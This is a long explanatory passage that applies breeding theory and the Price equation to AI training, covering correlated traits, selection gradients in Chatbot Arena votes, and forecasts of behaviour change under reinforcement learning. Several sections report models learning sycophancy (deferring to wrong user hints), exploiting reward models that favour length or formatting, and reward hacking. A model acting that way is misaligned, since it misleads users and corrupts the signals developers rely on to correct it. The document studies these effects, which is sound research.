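Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, looked for an explanation by calculating nine generations of selection on a computer. Their simulated animals had four genes. One affected only trait 1, and another only trait 2. The third, here called the helper gene, had a variant that raised both traits. The fourth, the trade-off gene, had a variant that raised trait 1 and lowered trait 2. The helper gene adds to the covariance between the traits, and the trade-off gene subtracts from it. Each contributes most when its two variants are equally common, and nothing once one variant has replaced the other.

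In the case they thought might be the most common in practice, all the effects were equal, the trade-off variant had a frequency of 0.2, and all the other variants had a frequency of 0.5. The helper gene then contributes 0.5 to the covariance and the trade-off gene −0.32, which leaves +0.18. A breeder who measured this would expect selection on either trait to raise the other. Selection for trait 2 did raise trait 1, by 0.38 standard deviations over the nine generations. But selection for trait 1 lowered trait 2 by 0.39, because it made the rare trade-off variant common. That gene's negative contribution grew while the helper gene's contribution ran out.

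Bohren and colleagues concluded that equal responses are more surprising than unequal ones. They also argued that forecasts of correlated responses become inaccurate sooner than forecasts for the selected trait itself. The contributions to a variance are all positive, while those to a covariance may be positive or negative and partly cancel. In the example, increasing the trade-off gene's contribution by a tenth would change the covariance by 18 per cent but the heritable variance of trait 1 by only about 2 per cent. Breeders would therefore need to measure G again in each generation.

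Four genes are very few, and with more of them the asymmetry takes more generations to develop. It depends on how far selection has moved the population towards its limit, and Bohren and colleagues expected the covariances to differ most about halfway there. But they also cite an earlier experiment on fruit flies in which selection for wing length and for thorax length gave responses close to those forecast.

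They also report the geneticist Lanoy Hazel's argument that, under selection for two traits at once, variants that improve both spread first, and once the whole population has them, the remaining variation consists increasingly of trade-offs. Data from poultry gave the idea some support. If it carries over to AI, a developer who selects for capability and candour together might find progress on both easy at first and harder later, even though neither trait has reached a limit.

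A single gene can make the responses to upward and downward selection unequal. *Divergent selection for natural antibodies in poultry* describes chickens that breeders selected for high or low levels of certain antibodies. By the seventh generation one type, IgM, had fallen by 2.71 genetic standard deviations in the low line and risen by only 1.92 in the high line. The gene *TLR1A* accounted for nearly all of the difference in size between these two changes.

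### How stable G is in practice

Biologists disagree about how long a measured G remains useful. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, G cannot stay stable over even tens to hundreds of generations, because mutation and chance change it unpredictably even without selection. A new environment can change G faster, and *Rapid evolutionary responses of life history traits to different experimentally-induced pollutions* found very rapid changes in roundworms exposed to pollutants. By contrast, *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, a study of eucalyptus trees, cites comparisons in which closely related species or populations had fairly similar matrices. Simulations find G stable under some conditions and unstable under others.

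A reasonable working rule is to trust G for the direction of a response over a few generations, but not for its size over many. Applying this rule to AI depends on what counts as a generation. One reinforcement learning run may contain hundreds of updates, but each may change the model only slightly, so the total change since G was last measured is a better guide to G's reliability than the number of updates.

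### What could play the part of G in AI systems

The easiest candidate to measure is the covariance among one model's answers. A researcher can sample several thousand answers, score each for correctness and candour, and calculate how the scores vary together. Since an answer keeps its traits from one version of the model to the next, all of this variation is heritable and G equals P, the covariance matrix of the measured traits. However, only differences between answers to the same prompt count, because training does not make one prompt more common than another. If a model is both less accurate and less candid on hard questions, that alone produces no correlated response. β is harder to estimate because the answers share the same weights, which makes an answer's own reward an imperfect guide to its fitness.

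The weights themselves are another candidate. Milocco and Uller (2026), in *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution*, show that when a gene's effect on a trait is small, it is proportional to how sensitive the trait is to whatever the gene alters during development, such as the strength of a chemical signal. Biologists rarely know the rules of development well enough to calculate these sensitivities. In a language model, researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the probability of a given answer. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and many learning algorithms share a form in which change equals a matrix times a slope. In selection the matrix holds covariances, and in learning algorithms it sets how far each parameter moves for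 a given slope.

A model with two weights shows how this could work. Raising the first weight by 1 raises capability by 1 and lowers candour by 0.3. Raising the second by 1 raises candour by 0.64 and does not change capability. We find the counterpart of a covariance by multiplying the two traits' sensitivities to each weight and adding the results: (1 × −0.3) + (0 × 0.64) = −0.3. The same calculation for each trait with itself gives 1 for capability and about 0.5 for candour, so this model has the same G as the invented population above. A training step that follows a gradient of 0.4 on capability raises the first weight by 0.4, which raises capability by 0.4 and lowers candour by 0.12. Real models have billions of weights, the sensitivities change during training, and the calculation is accurate only for small steps. Frank presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis,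 so it does not establish that such forecasts would be good enough to use.

For whole models, the natural method is to compare parents with offspring, as breeders do. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) applied this method to simulated evolution, plotting the speed and number of limbs of offspring robots against the average of their parents and taking the slope of the fitted line as the heritability. Plotting the offspring's candour against the parents' capability in the same way would estimate the covariance in G.

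Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, where developers often fine-tune a parent model to produce offspring. Related models resembled each other more than unrelated ones did. But two offspring of the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its offspring, because changes tended to go in the same direction, such as from many languages towards English only. The Price equation would include a shift shared by all offspring in its transmission term. Lande's equation has no term for such a shift, so its forecast for candour would be wrong if fine-tuning usually lowered candour whatever the parent was like.

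Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, rather than their behaviour. To estimate G for capability and candour, researchers would have to test parents and offspring on both traits. They would also need to know which model came from which, but *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face lacked this information. It proposes reconstructing the family trees from the weights, which differ more between distant relatives. That is possible only where developers publish the weights. Even then, a parent and its offspring may score alike because their developers used the same training data, so the resemblance might not hold for a developer who used different data.

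## Selection gradients: separating direct from indirect selection

Predicting a correlated response with Lande's equation requires estimates of the selection gradients, β. The selection differential, S, is easier to measure because it is the difference between the average of the selected variants and the average of all variants. But S combines direct selection on a trait with indirect selection through correlated traits. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate the two.

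### Lande and Arnold's regression

Their method is multiple regression, which predicts one quantity from several others at once. With two traits, the equation is:

w = a + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + error

Here w is an individual's relative fitness, z₁ and z₂ are its trait values, a is a constant, and β₁ and β₂ are the gradients.

The trait covariance matrix, P, links the gradients to the differentials. Holsinger shows that each differential is the sum of a direct and an indirect part:

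S₁ = (variance of trait 1 × β₁) + (covariance of traits 1 and 2 × β₂)

Each trait has one such equation, so a researcher who has measured S and P can solve the equations for the gradients. In matrix notation, the solution is β = P⁻¹S.

The calculation uses P, not G, so it requires no knowledge of inheritance. A researcher could measure how strongly voters favour short answers without knowing whether next year's model will be briefer. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reports that field biologists had previously estimated selection one trait at a time. Lande and Arnold offered their method partly to answer Gould and Lewontin, who had criticised biologists for explaining traits as adaptations without strong evidence.

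One of their examples was a set of 94 shield bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Of these, 39 were alive and 55 were dead. Holsinger gives the results for four body measurements, in standard deviations:

| Measurement | Differential | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Scutellum (a plate on the back) | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 |

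The survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average, but this could have been chance. With the other measurements held constant, a larger thorax clearly improved a bug's odds of survival. But bugs with larger thoraxes also tended to have larger wings (the correlation was 0.71), and large wings were a serious disadvantage. Multiplying each measurement's gradient by its correlation with the thorax gives 0.58 for the thorax itself, −0.53 for the wing, −0.10 for the scutellum and −0.02 for the head. These add up to −0.07, which matches the measured differential of −0.06 apart from rounding.

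The scutellum shows the opposite pattern. Its differential was statistically significant, but its gradient, with a standard error of 0.15, was not. A small scutellum may have been a hitchhiking trait that survivors had mainly because they had small wings.

### Quality and length

The same calculation works for a chatbot's answers. Suppose a researcher scores many answers for quality and length, and scales both so that their variance is 1. The correlation between them is 0.6. The answers that raters choose are on average 0.30 standard deviations better and 0.20 standard deviations longer than the full set. The two equations are then:

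0.30 = β(quality) + 0.6 × β(length)
0.20 = 0.6 × β(quality) + β(length)

The solution is a gradient of about 0.28 on quality and 0.03 on length. Direct selection accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.20 differential for length. The other 0.17 (0.6 × 0.28) is indirect selection, or hitchhiking, because raters chose better answers and the better answers were longer.

A researcher who had recorded only length would have found a slope of 0.20 and might have concluded that raters like long answers. Knowing both differentials would not have been enough to correct this mistake, because the gradients also depend on the correlation between quality and length. If that correlation had been 0.2, the same differentials would have given a gradient of 0.15 on length, and most of the selection on length would have been direct.

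### Chatbot Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts the chance of a win from the difference between the two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the answers' length and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages to this regression. Each of these four features is measured as the difference between the two answers divided by their total. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

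In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers, which a language model sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. The coefficients for the original four features were:

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | Length and formatting | With tone and emojis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
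| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Lists seem to win votes when the regression leaves out length. Adding length cuts their coefficient by nearly three quarters, so most of their apparent advantage was indirect. Adding formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. If one unit of the length feature is a standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.249 raises the chance of winning between two otherwise equal models from 50 to 56 per cent. Taking votes as fitness, the longer answer has a relative fitness of 56/50, or 1.12, which gives a gradient of about 0.12.

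Adjusting for all four features in the regression moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th in the rankings, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In the 2025 version, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026. Emojis made almost no difference.

These coefficients come close to selection gradients, but the regression has no score for the quality of each answer. Its only measure of quality is the model's strength, which reflects how good that model is on average. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression attributes some of the effect of quality to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that step-by-step explanations can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The Arena results are therefore good evidence that lists succeed mostly because the answers containing them are longer, but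 weaker evidence that voters reward length itself.

### Matching beliefs and equalising lengths

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues applied a similar regression to sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which examined models that are now several generations old. They took pairs of answers from an existing set of human comparisons and had a language model label features such as truthfulness, relevance and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted people's choices from all the features together. People were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even with the other labelled features held constant.

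This is a positive gradient on agreement, which suggests that people's choices select for agreement itself. If agreement had only been hitchhiking on accuracy, its coefficient should have been near zero once the regression included truthfulness. However, that inference depends on how good the truthfulness labels were. Where users are usually right, any accuracy the labels missed would look like an effect of agreement.

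AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model judges a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the difference in length and other relevant features, then recalculates the preferences with the difference in length set to zero. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

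The adjusted judge agrees better with human voters, but its score may still reflect length as well as quality, because the voters themselves may have favoured longer answers.

### Biases of human and model judges

A selection gradient depends on who is choosing, so one estimated from human votes may not hold for a model judge. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that model judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. The judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

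Developers can also create such a bias by accident. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models trained on human comparisons prefer lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also finds that less than 1 per cent of biased training data can cause a significant bias. Language models can rank higher by exploiting these preferences. Estimating gradients for the human raters alone would therefore miss some of the selection that a model undergoes in training.

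### Conditions for a causal reading

A gradient is evidence that a trait causes success only if the regression includes every other important trait that is correlated with it and affects fitness. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that the forecasts of Lande's equation cover only measured traits. The alternative they discuss, which estimates the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness, avoids this limit but cannot separate direct from indirect selection. Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw recommended in 1987 treating any gradient as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

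Comparisons of chatbots have an advantage over field studies here because two answers in the Arena respond to the same prompt, whereas two birds may live in different territories. An easy question therefore can't make one answer look better than the other. The answers can still differ in many other ways. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a similar voting site, adds loading time to the controls. Voters may prefer a faster answer regardless of its text.

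*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers some hope that the list of relevant traits is short. In the study, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of Arena answers and gave a reason for each preference. They chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35 per cent of the time, suggesting that the study's 21 categories cover most of the reasons people give. But people may not know their own reasons. A rater swayed by length could honestly report that the longer answer was more thorough.

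The traits must also vary independently enough for the regression to separate their effects. If two traits have a correlation of 0.6, a researcher needs about 1.6 times as many answers to estimate a gradient as precisely as with uncorrelated traits. This rises to about 5 times at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 times at 0.99. Small errors can also change a gradient's sign. If the differential for length in the earlier example had been 0.16 instead of 0.20, the gradient would have been −0.03, and length would have appeared to be a slight disadvantage. According to Svensson, published gradients for wild populations average 0.16 per standard deviation, but repeated studies suggest that the true average could be as low as 0.05 after correction for sampling error.

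The choice of fitness measure can also change the answer. At TREC, a series of competitions for search systems, the organisers judged two systems that look up documents and write answers from them. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports that assessors strongly preferred the first system in the first batch of topics (a rating of 1,213 against 1,063). The second system scored higher on a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. A regression on checklist scores would estimate selection for including those facts, but it would not show why assessors preferred the first system. Similarly, an Arena vote records a first impression of an answer, while a firm that pays for a model for a year may care more about mistakes it discovers later.

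Lande and Arnold's basic regression also assumes that each additional unit of a trait has the same effect. Researchers can relax this assumption by adding squared terms, which allow an intermediate value to be best, and products of traits, which allow the effect of one trait to depend on another. The effect of tone in the Arena is not linear. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. They could detect this because they sorted tone into five separate categories instead of scoring it on a single scale from negative to positive.

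The regression treats every trait as acting on fitness directly. Svensson describes other arrangements, such as a chain in which one trait affects a second and only the second affects fitness. If longer answers win votes because they look thorough, a regression that included raters' scores for thoroughness might give length a gradient of zero. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls the difference in length a "mediator", meaning a step between a cause and its effect. If a careful model wins partly because it explains more, equalising lengths removes some of an advantage it deserves.

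*Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated rounds of selection and reproduction can leave two traits correlated even though neither causes the other. Researchers who model selection as a single filtering step may wrongly infer a causal link between the traits, or direct selection on both. Today's chatbots descend from models that won earlier comparisons, so a correlation between the warmth and length of their answers, for example, could be left over from what earlier raters liked.

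### Raters whose weights changed

Even a well-estimated gradient describes selection only in the population the researcher measured. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from training a large language model. Every two weeks, raters compared answers from the latest checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with other models' answers to 200 to 300 prompts. They stated an overall preference and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on nine attributes, including coverage (whether the answer dealt with every part of the request in enough depth) and focus (whether it avoided tangents, filler and repetition).

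For the early, weaker checkpoints, coverage had the largest weight in raters' preferences. As the checkpoints improved, weight shifted from coverage to focus. A plausible explanation is that raters care a lot about missing content when answers often leave things out, and notice padding once omissions are rare. A developer who kept using the early weights would have kept rewarding fuller answers after raters began to prefer tighter ones. Reflection AI periodically recalibrated its automatic judge against fresh human ratings. It also subtracted a length penalty from the reward, because its reward model scored longer responses higher.

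The shift in weights calls for caution. The nine scores largely reflected a single "quality" factor, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. When attributes are so closely related, it is hard to estimate the weight of any one of them, and some of the change between batches could be noise. The same people also supplied both the attribute scores and the preferences, so a rater who liked an answer might have scored it highly on everything.

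### Checking a gradient without an experiment

Researchers who can't run an experiment can at least check whether a gradient behaves as a causal effect should. Dobson, Pick and colleagues, in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, suggest measuring the same individuals repeatedly and estimating the gradient at several levels. If a trait affects fitness, a given increase in it should bring the same advantage between individuals as between years for the same individual. Gradients that differ between levels suggest that something other than the trait is responsible.

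A study of chatbots could compare answers both between models and within them. Suppose that models with longer answers win more votes, with a gradient of 0.20, but that the longer of two answers from the same model does no better than the shorter one. If half the variance in length lies between models and half within them, a regression on all the answers together would give a gradient of 0.10, which matches neither the 0.20 between models nor the zero within them. Some other property of the wordier models is more likely than length to be winning the votes.

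Dobson and colleagues note two exceptions. First, errors in measuring a trait can make the gradient within individuals look too small. Second, where fitness depends on how an individual compares with its immediate competitors, which biologists call soft selection, differences between environments should have no effect. Arena votes are a clear case of soft selection. A prompt that leads both models to write long answers gives neither an advantage, so only the difference between the two answers matters.

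### Testing a gradient by editing answers

The most direct check is an experiment like Andersson's with widowbirds' tails. In the quality and length example, if a researcher lengthened randomly chosen answers by one standard deviation without changing their quality, the answers' relative fitness should rise by about 0.03. A rise of 0.20 would mean that the regression's estimate for quality had included an effect of length, perhaps because long answers had received higher quality scores merely for being long.

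Random editing also deals with two of the difficulties above. It breaks the correlation between the edited trait and everything else about the original answers, including traits that nobody measured. It measures the trait's total effect, including any effect that works through an intermediate step such as looking thorough, which a regression leaves out if it holds that step constant.

Formatting is the easiest trait to edit, because a short program can remove bold type and headers without changing the words. Length is harder to edit because padding an answer usually adds repetition, which raters may dislike regardless of length. A careful experiment would therefore include control answers rewritten at the same length, like the tails that Andersson cut and reglued. LMSYS said in 2024 that it intended to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

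*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) tested how crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that brevity and poor grammar themselves lower an answer's ratings, although the comparison depends on how serious the researchers made each flaw. The paper proposes rating each quality separately instead of giving one overall score. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations.

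Editing can also test traits that a regression cannot. The biologist Alan Grafen objected in 1988 that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, while most biologists want to know why a trait exists, and he recommended altering the trait to find out. Svensson replies that many biologists are interested in selection in progress, and that the regression can also detect selection that keeps a trait near its current value. Grafen's advice is still useful when a trait no longer varies. If every chatbot apologised before correcting a user, a regression would have no answers without the apology to compare, but a researcher could delete the apology from half the answers and see whether those answers lost votes.

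## Unrewarded traits that change during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leaves a much more complete record of selection than a field study or a market does, because a researcher can save the model before and after every update and compare the two versions. Soubki and colleagues used such records to track traits that the reward rule did not include, in one simulation and two experiments with small language models.

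### Measuring selection among answers

At each update, answers to prompts kept out of training were sampled from the model before the update and scored for the trait. An answer's fitness is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The covariance between fitness and trait score is the selection term in the Price equation.

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as probable. The other answers become about 0.93 times as probable, since the total must stay at 100 per cent. The covariance is 0.04, and flattery rises from 40 to 44 per cent. To check their estimates, Soubki and colleagues drew separate answers from the earlier and later models and measured the change directly.

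This calculation does not include the reward. An answer may become more probable because it earned a reward, because training rewarded a different answer that depends on the same weights, or by chance. Soubki and colleagues call an untargeted trait a positive hitchhiker over a stretch of training if its selection terms average more than zero, and a negative one if they average less than zero. For a trait of the text itself, those terms add up to the whole change in the trait's average, so the definition covers every untargeted trait of the text whose average ends higher or lower than it began. The definition is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it is much broader than Sober's test.

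### A simulation with a known cause

In the simulation, the researchers decided in advance what would cause the reward. The "model" was a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality, and better answers were more likely to earn a reward. Each answer also had or lacked a certain trait. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, but gave it no influence on the reward.

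Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. Because the table lists every possible answer, the Price equation accounted for the change exactly. The researchers then estimated the change from samples, as they would have to with a language model. With at least 64 sampled answers per update, the estimate of the total change was off by at most about half a percentage point. Smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

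The trait is a hitchhiker by Sober's test, but inheritance is unusually simple here because each answer has its own entry in the table. Rewarding one answer therefore doesn't affect the answers to other prompts, whereas in a language model it would.

### Arithmetic questions with hints

The first language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four options all within 20 of the correct value. Each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The model had to reply with a single letter and could write at most 16 tokens, which left little room to work out the answer in writing. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint.

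The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and a sixth condition had no hints. The researchers ran each condition three times with different random seeds, for a total of 18 runs.

The sycophancy test gave every model 512 new questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. If the correct answer is A, for example, one version might suggest B and the other C. The score is how much more often the model chooses B when the hint is B than when it is C. A model that always copies the hint scores 1, while one that ignores hints scores 0, even if it tends to choose B.

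In the table below, the second and third columns follow from the design by arithmetic, and the last gives the result after training.

| Training hints that were right | Correct if the model follows the hint | Correct if it picks another option at random | Wrong hints followed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Almost no effect |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Almost no effect |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Almost all |
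| 75% | 75% | 8% | Almost all |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Almost all |

Models trained without hints also ended with a score near zero. In every condition, the Price estimate of the total change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change.

### Whether following hints was a hitchhiking trait

A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so following a hint that is right half the time doubles its reward. A model that could solve more than half of the questions unaided would lose reward by following such hints. The small Qwen model probably solved fewer than half, since training led it to follow the hints instead of its own answers.

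Whether this is hitchhiking depends on whether the trait belongs to an answer or to the model. Agreement with the hint is a hitchhiking trait of a single answer. If the answer is "B", changing the hint from B to C turns agreement into disagreement but doesn't affect whether the answer is right or what reward it gets. The model's habit of choosing whatever option the hint names, however, is selected for because it causes higher reward. A model that had been guessing would raise its average reward from 0.25 to 0.5 by acquiring this habit.

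The second description fits the experiment better because the sycophancy score measures the habit by comparing the same model under two hints. Correctness is how the habit earns reward, like the polar bear's camouflage, so the test should not hold correctness constant.

The results don't distinguish between the two descriptions, because agreement is correlated with correctness in exactly the conditions where following the hint beats guessing. A stronger test would use a model that already solved nearly every question. Following hints that were right 75 per cent of the time would reduce its reward, although most of its rewarded answers would still agree with the hint. If such a model came to depend on hints, the habit would have spread without increasing the model's reward.

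When hints were right only 10 per cent of the time, a model that was guessing could have raised its reward from 0.25 to 0.3 by avoiding the suggested option. A model that did so consistently would have scored about −0.33 for sycophancy, but the measured score stayed near zero. This gain in reward may have been too small for the models to learn from in 100 updates.

The experiment is still relevant to safety because rewarding only correct answers can teach a weak model to defer to users who are right more often than it is, and the model may keep deferring when those users are wrong. The grader never made a mistake, so the models were not exploiting a flaw in it.

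### Features inside a model

In the second language-model experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which has about two billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The traits were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of components, some of which people can recognise as concepts. Before training, the researchers chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained the model in three runs of 20 updates each, with 256 answers per update.

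The researchers took the features from layer 12 of the model's 24 layers (numbered from 0) and trained only later layers. The transmission term was therefore zero, because a given text produced the same activity at layer 12 throughout training. Features that began with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising afterwards, from 16 per cent in the early batches to 63 per cent in the last. For the ten correlated features, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

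When the researchers let every layer change, transmission mattered too. On average, it was 55 per cent as large as the total change for the positively correlated features, compared with 2 per cent for the negatively correlated ones. For one feature, selection and transmission had opposite effects. After three updates, the model was writing more of the kind of text that had originally activated the feature, which contributed about +0.10. But the same text now activated it less, which contributed about −0.15, so the feature's average fell. The first estimates depended heavily on a few answers, but fresh samples gave nearly the same results.

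This makes internal traits harder to monitor. If a signal that developers associate with honesty weakened during training, the model might be giving fewer honest answers or representing honesty differently. Soubki and colleagues did not interpret their 15 features, so the experiment does not show that any safety property changed.

### From accounting to forecasting

The close fit in these experiments shows that the researchers measured the changes correctly, not that they could have predicted them. The Price equation is an identity, and they calculated fitness from the updated model, after the change had taken place. The direction of change in the internal features is better evidence that hitchhiking is predictable, because Soubki and colleagues measured the correlations with reward before training began.

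To forecast a trait, researchers also need a rule for how fitness will change as training continues. Reflection AI borrowed one from population genetics while training its Beam model. Let π be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and let g be how much higher those answers score than the others, in standard deviations of reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. The forecast is:

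Change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

The log-odds are the logarithm of π/(1 − π), and κη is a constant that describes how fast a model learns under a given training recipe. The company measured π and g from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning, and estimated κη from one completed run.

In group-based training, an update favours a behaviour in proportion to how often it appears, π, and to how far its rewards exceed the group's average. Answers with the behaviour earn g more reward than the others but only g(1 − π) more than the average, because the average includes them. Multiplying this by π gives gπ(1 − π). The other answers become less favoured by the same amount, so the formula has a factor of 2.

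The starting frequency therefore strongly affects how quickly a behaviour spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that 2κηg is 0.1. A behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers would reach 50 per cent after about 130 batches. One that started at 1 per cent would still be just above 1 per cent by then, and would need nearly 1,100 batches to reach 50 per cent. A behaviour becomes less frequent if g is negative and stays at the same frequency if g is zero.

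Reflection AI made use of the dependence on starting frequency when training Beam. The company wanted the model to decline factual questions when it did not know the answer, but the model rarely did so at first. The company therefore added examples to supervised fine-tuning, about two-thirds of them refusals to guess, so that reinforcement learning could select for this behavior.

The g in this formula is more like a selection differential than a selection gradient. The formula can therefore predict that bulleted lists will become more common, but not whether the reward model gives higher scores for the lists themselves or for some other trait of the answers that contain them.

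### How well the forecasts worked

The largest test concerned the reward itself, which a version of the formula predicts will rise faster when the rewards within a group vary more. Across 318 training runs, these forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best the starting model could achieve in several attempts. The result supports the general approach but does not measure how well the formula forecasts particular behaviours.

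Reflection AI reports that the formula predicted whether different reward functions would increase or suppress a given misbehaviour. The company used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes to discourage templated answers and unnecessary formatting. The forecasts are harder to judge than those for reward, because the company gives no comparable correlation or success rate for them.

Beam also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations after training on some tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The company had to add penalties to reduce this. The formula ignores this kind of spread because it treats each behaviour separately. *SimHack* (2026) proposes a simulation that accounts for it. The method uses earlier training runs to estimate how outcomes on one prompt alter behaviour on others, then simulates a planned run many times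 to predict when reward hacking will begin.

Forecasts also become unreliable as training goes on. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a method for predicting how a proposed change to the reward model will affect a trait. It calculates how the change in each answer's score varies with the trait across the starting model's answers. In one test with six conditions, the forecast put the runs in nearly the right order after 20 to 30 steps, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.89 for two outcomes (1 means the order is exactly right, and −1 means it is exactly reversed). By step 200, the actual order was largely the reverse of the forecast. In a repeat with the kind of group-based training that Soubki and colleagues used, the rank correlation for the first outcome went from 0.89 to −0.83. The model's response to one change in how the reward model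 valued headers grew to two or three times the forecast.

The same method did better on three real upgrades of a reward model, where it correctly predicted the direction of every early change and the effects did not later reverse. As in animal breeding, the covariance was most reliable for the direction of early changes.

### Image generators trained on their own output

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to apply breeding theory to an image generator. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, they repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, each time on the pictures it had generated in the round before. Picture quality began to fall in the third round.

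The most important factor was the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. Over the rounds, pictures made with a high setting developed exaggerated detail, repeated patterns and saturated colours, while those made with a low setting became blurred. People often choose a high setting because it makes the first pictures look better, and the later damage is a side effect of that choice.

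Yoon and colleagues modelled the change with the breeder's equation, treating the amount of fine detail as the trait. They treated a high guidance setting as equivalent to a breeder keeping only the 5 per cent of pictures with the most detail, and a low setting as equivalent to keeping the 30 per cent with the least. The model predicts that average detail will drift by a roughly constant amount per round while its variance settles at a fixed level, and it matched the measured averages well over six rounds. However, the percentages only describe the guidance setting, since nobody discarded any pictures, so the match is better evidence that the equation can describe this drift than that it could have forecast it.

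### Selection among training recipes

Selection can also act on the recipe that produces a model. Dalla Riva counts this recipe among the things a successor inherits. He treats updates within a single training run as development, like an animal's growth, and applies the Price equation only to whole models that developers copy, modify or abandon. The equation's algebra also holds for a model's answers, but his distinction highlights a second round of selection, among whole models, that can favour different traits.

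Dalla Riva simulated this with a population of tiny language models, in which better-performing models were more likely to become parents. Selection tended, weakly but persistently, to reduce the models' average error over the generations. The experiment imposed the link between success and reproduction, and he considers his assumptions more plausible in such a laboratory population than in the commercial market.

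The development of Beam included a small amount of selection among training recipes. Under the first recipe for training on conversations, the model's scores peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. Under the second, scores stopped improving early. Reflection AI kept the third, which used stronger judges than the first and fixed faults in the reward that remained in the second.

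A recipe's advantage may not be visible until later in training. When the company rewrote its example conversations to make the reasoning shorter and less formulaic, the model's score before reinforcement learning did not change, but it then rose much faster under identical reinforcement learning. A developer comparing the two recipes would have had no reason to prefer either until after that stage, when they would have chosen the shorter reasoning, together with any other traits that the new examples had given the model.

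## Shared mechanisms and co-occurrence as causes of correlated traits

A developer who adopts a new training recipe because it shortens a model's reasoning may find that the model has also become blunter. A single change inside the model may have produced both traits, or the new examples may have taught them separately. The next version will probably be brief and blunt in either case, but the cause matters if the developer wants to keep the brevity and lose the bluntness.

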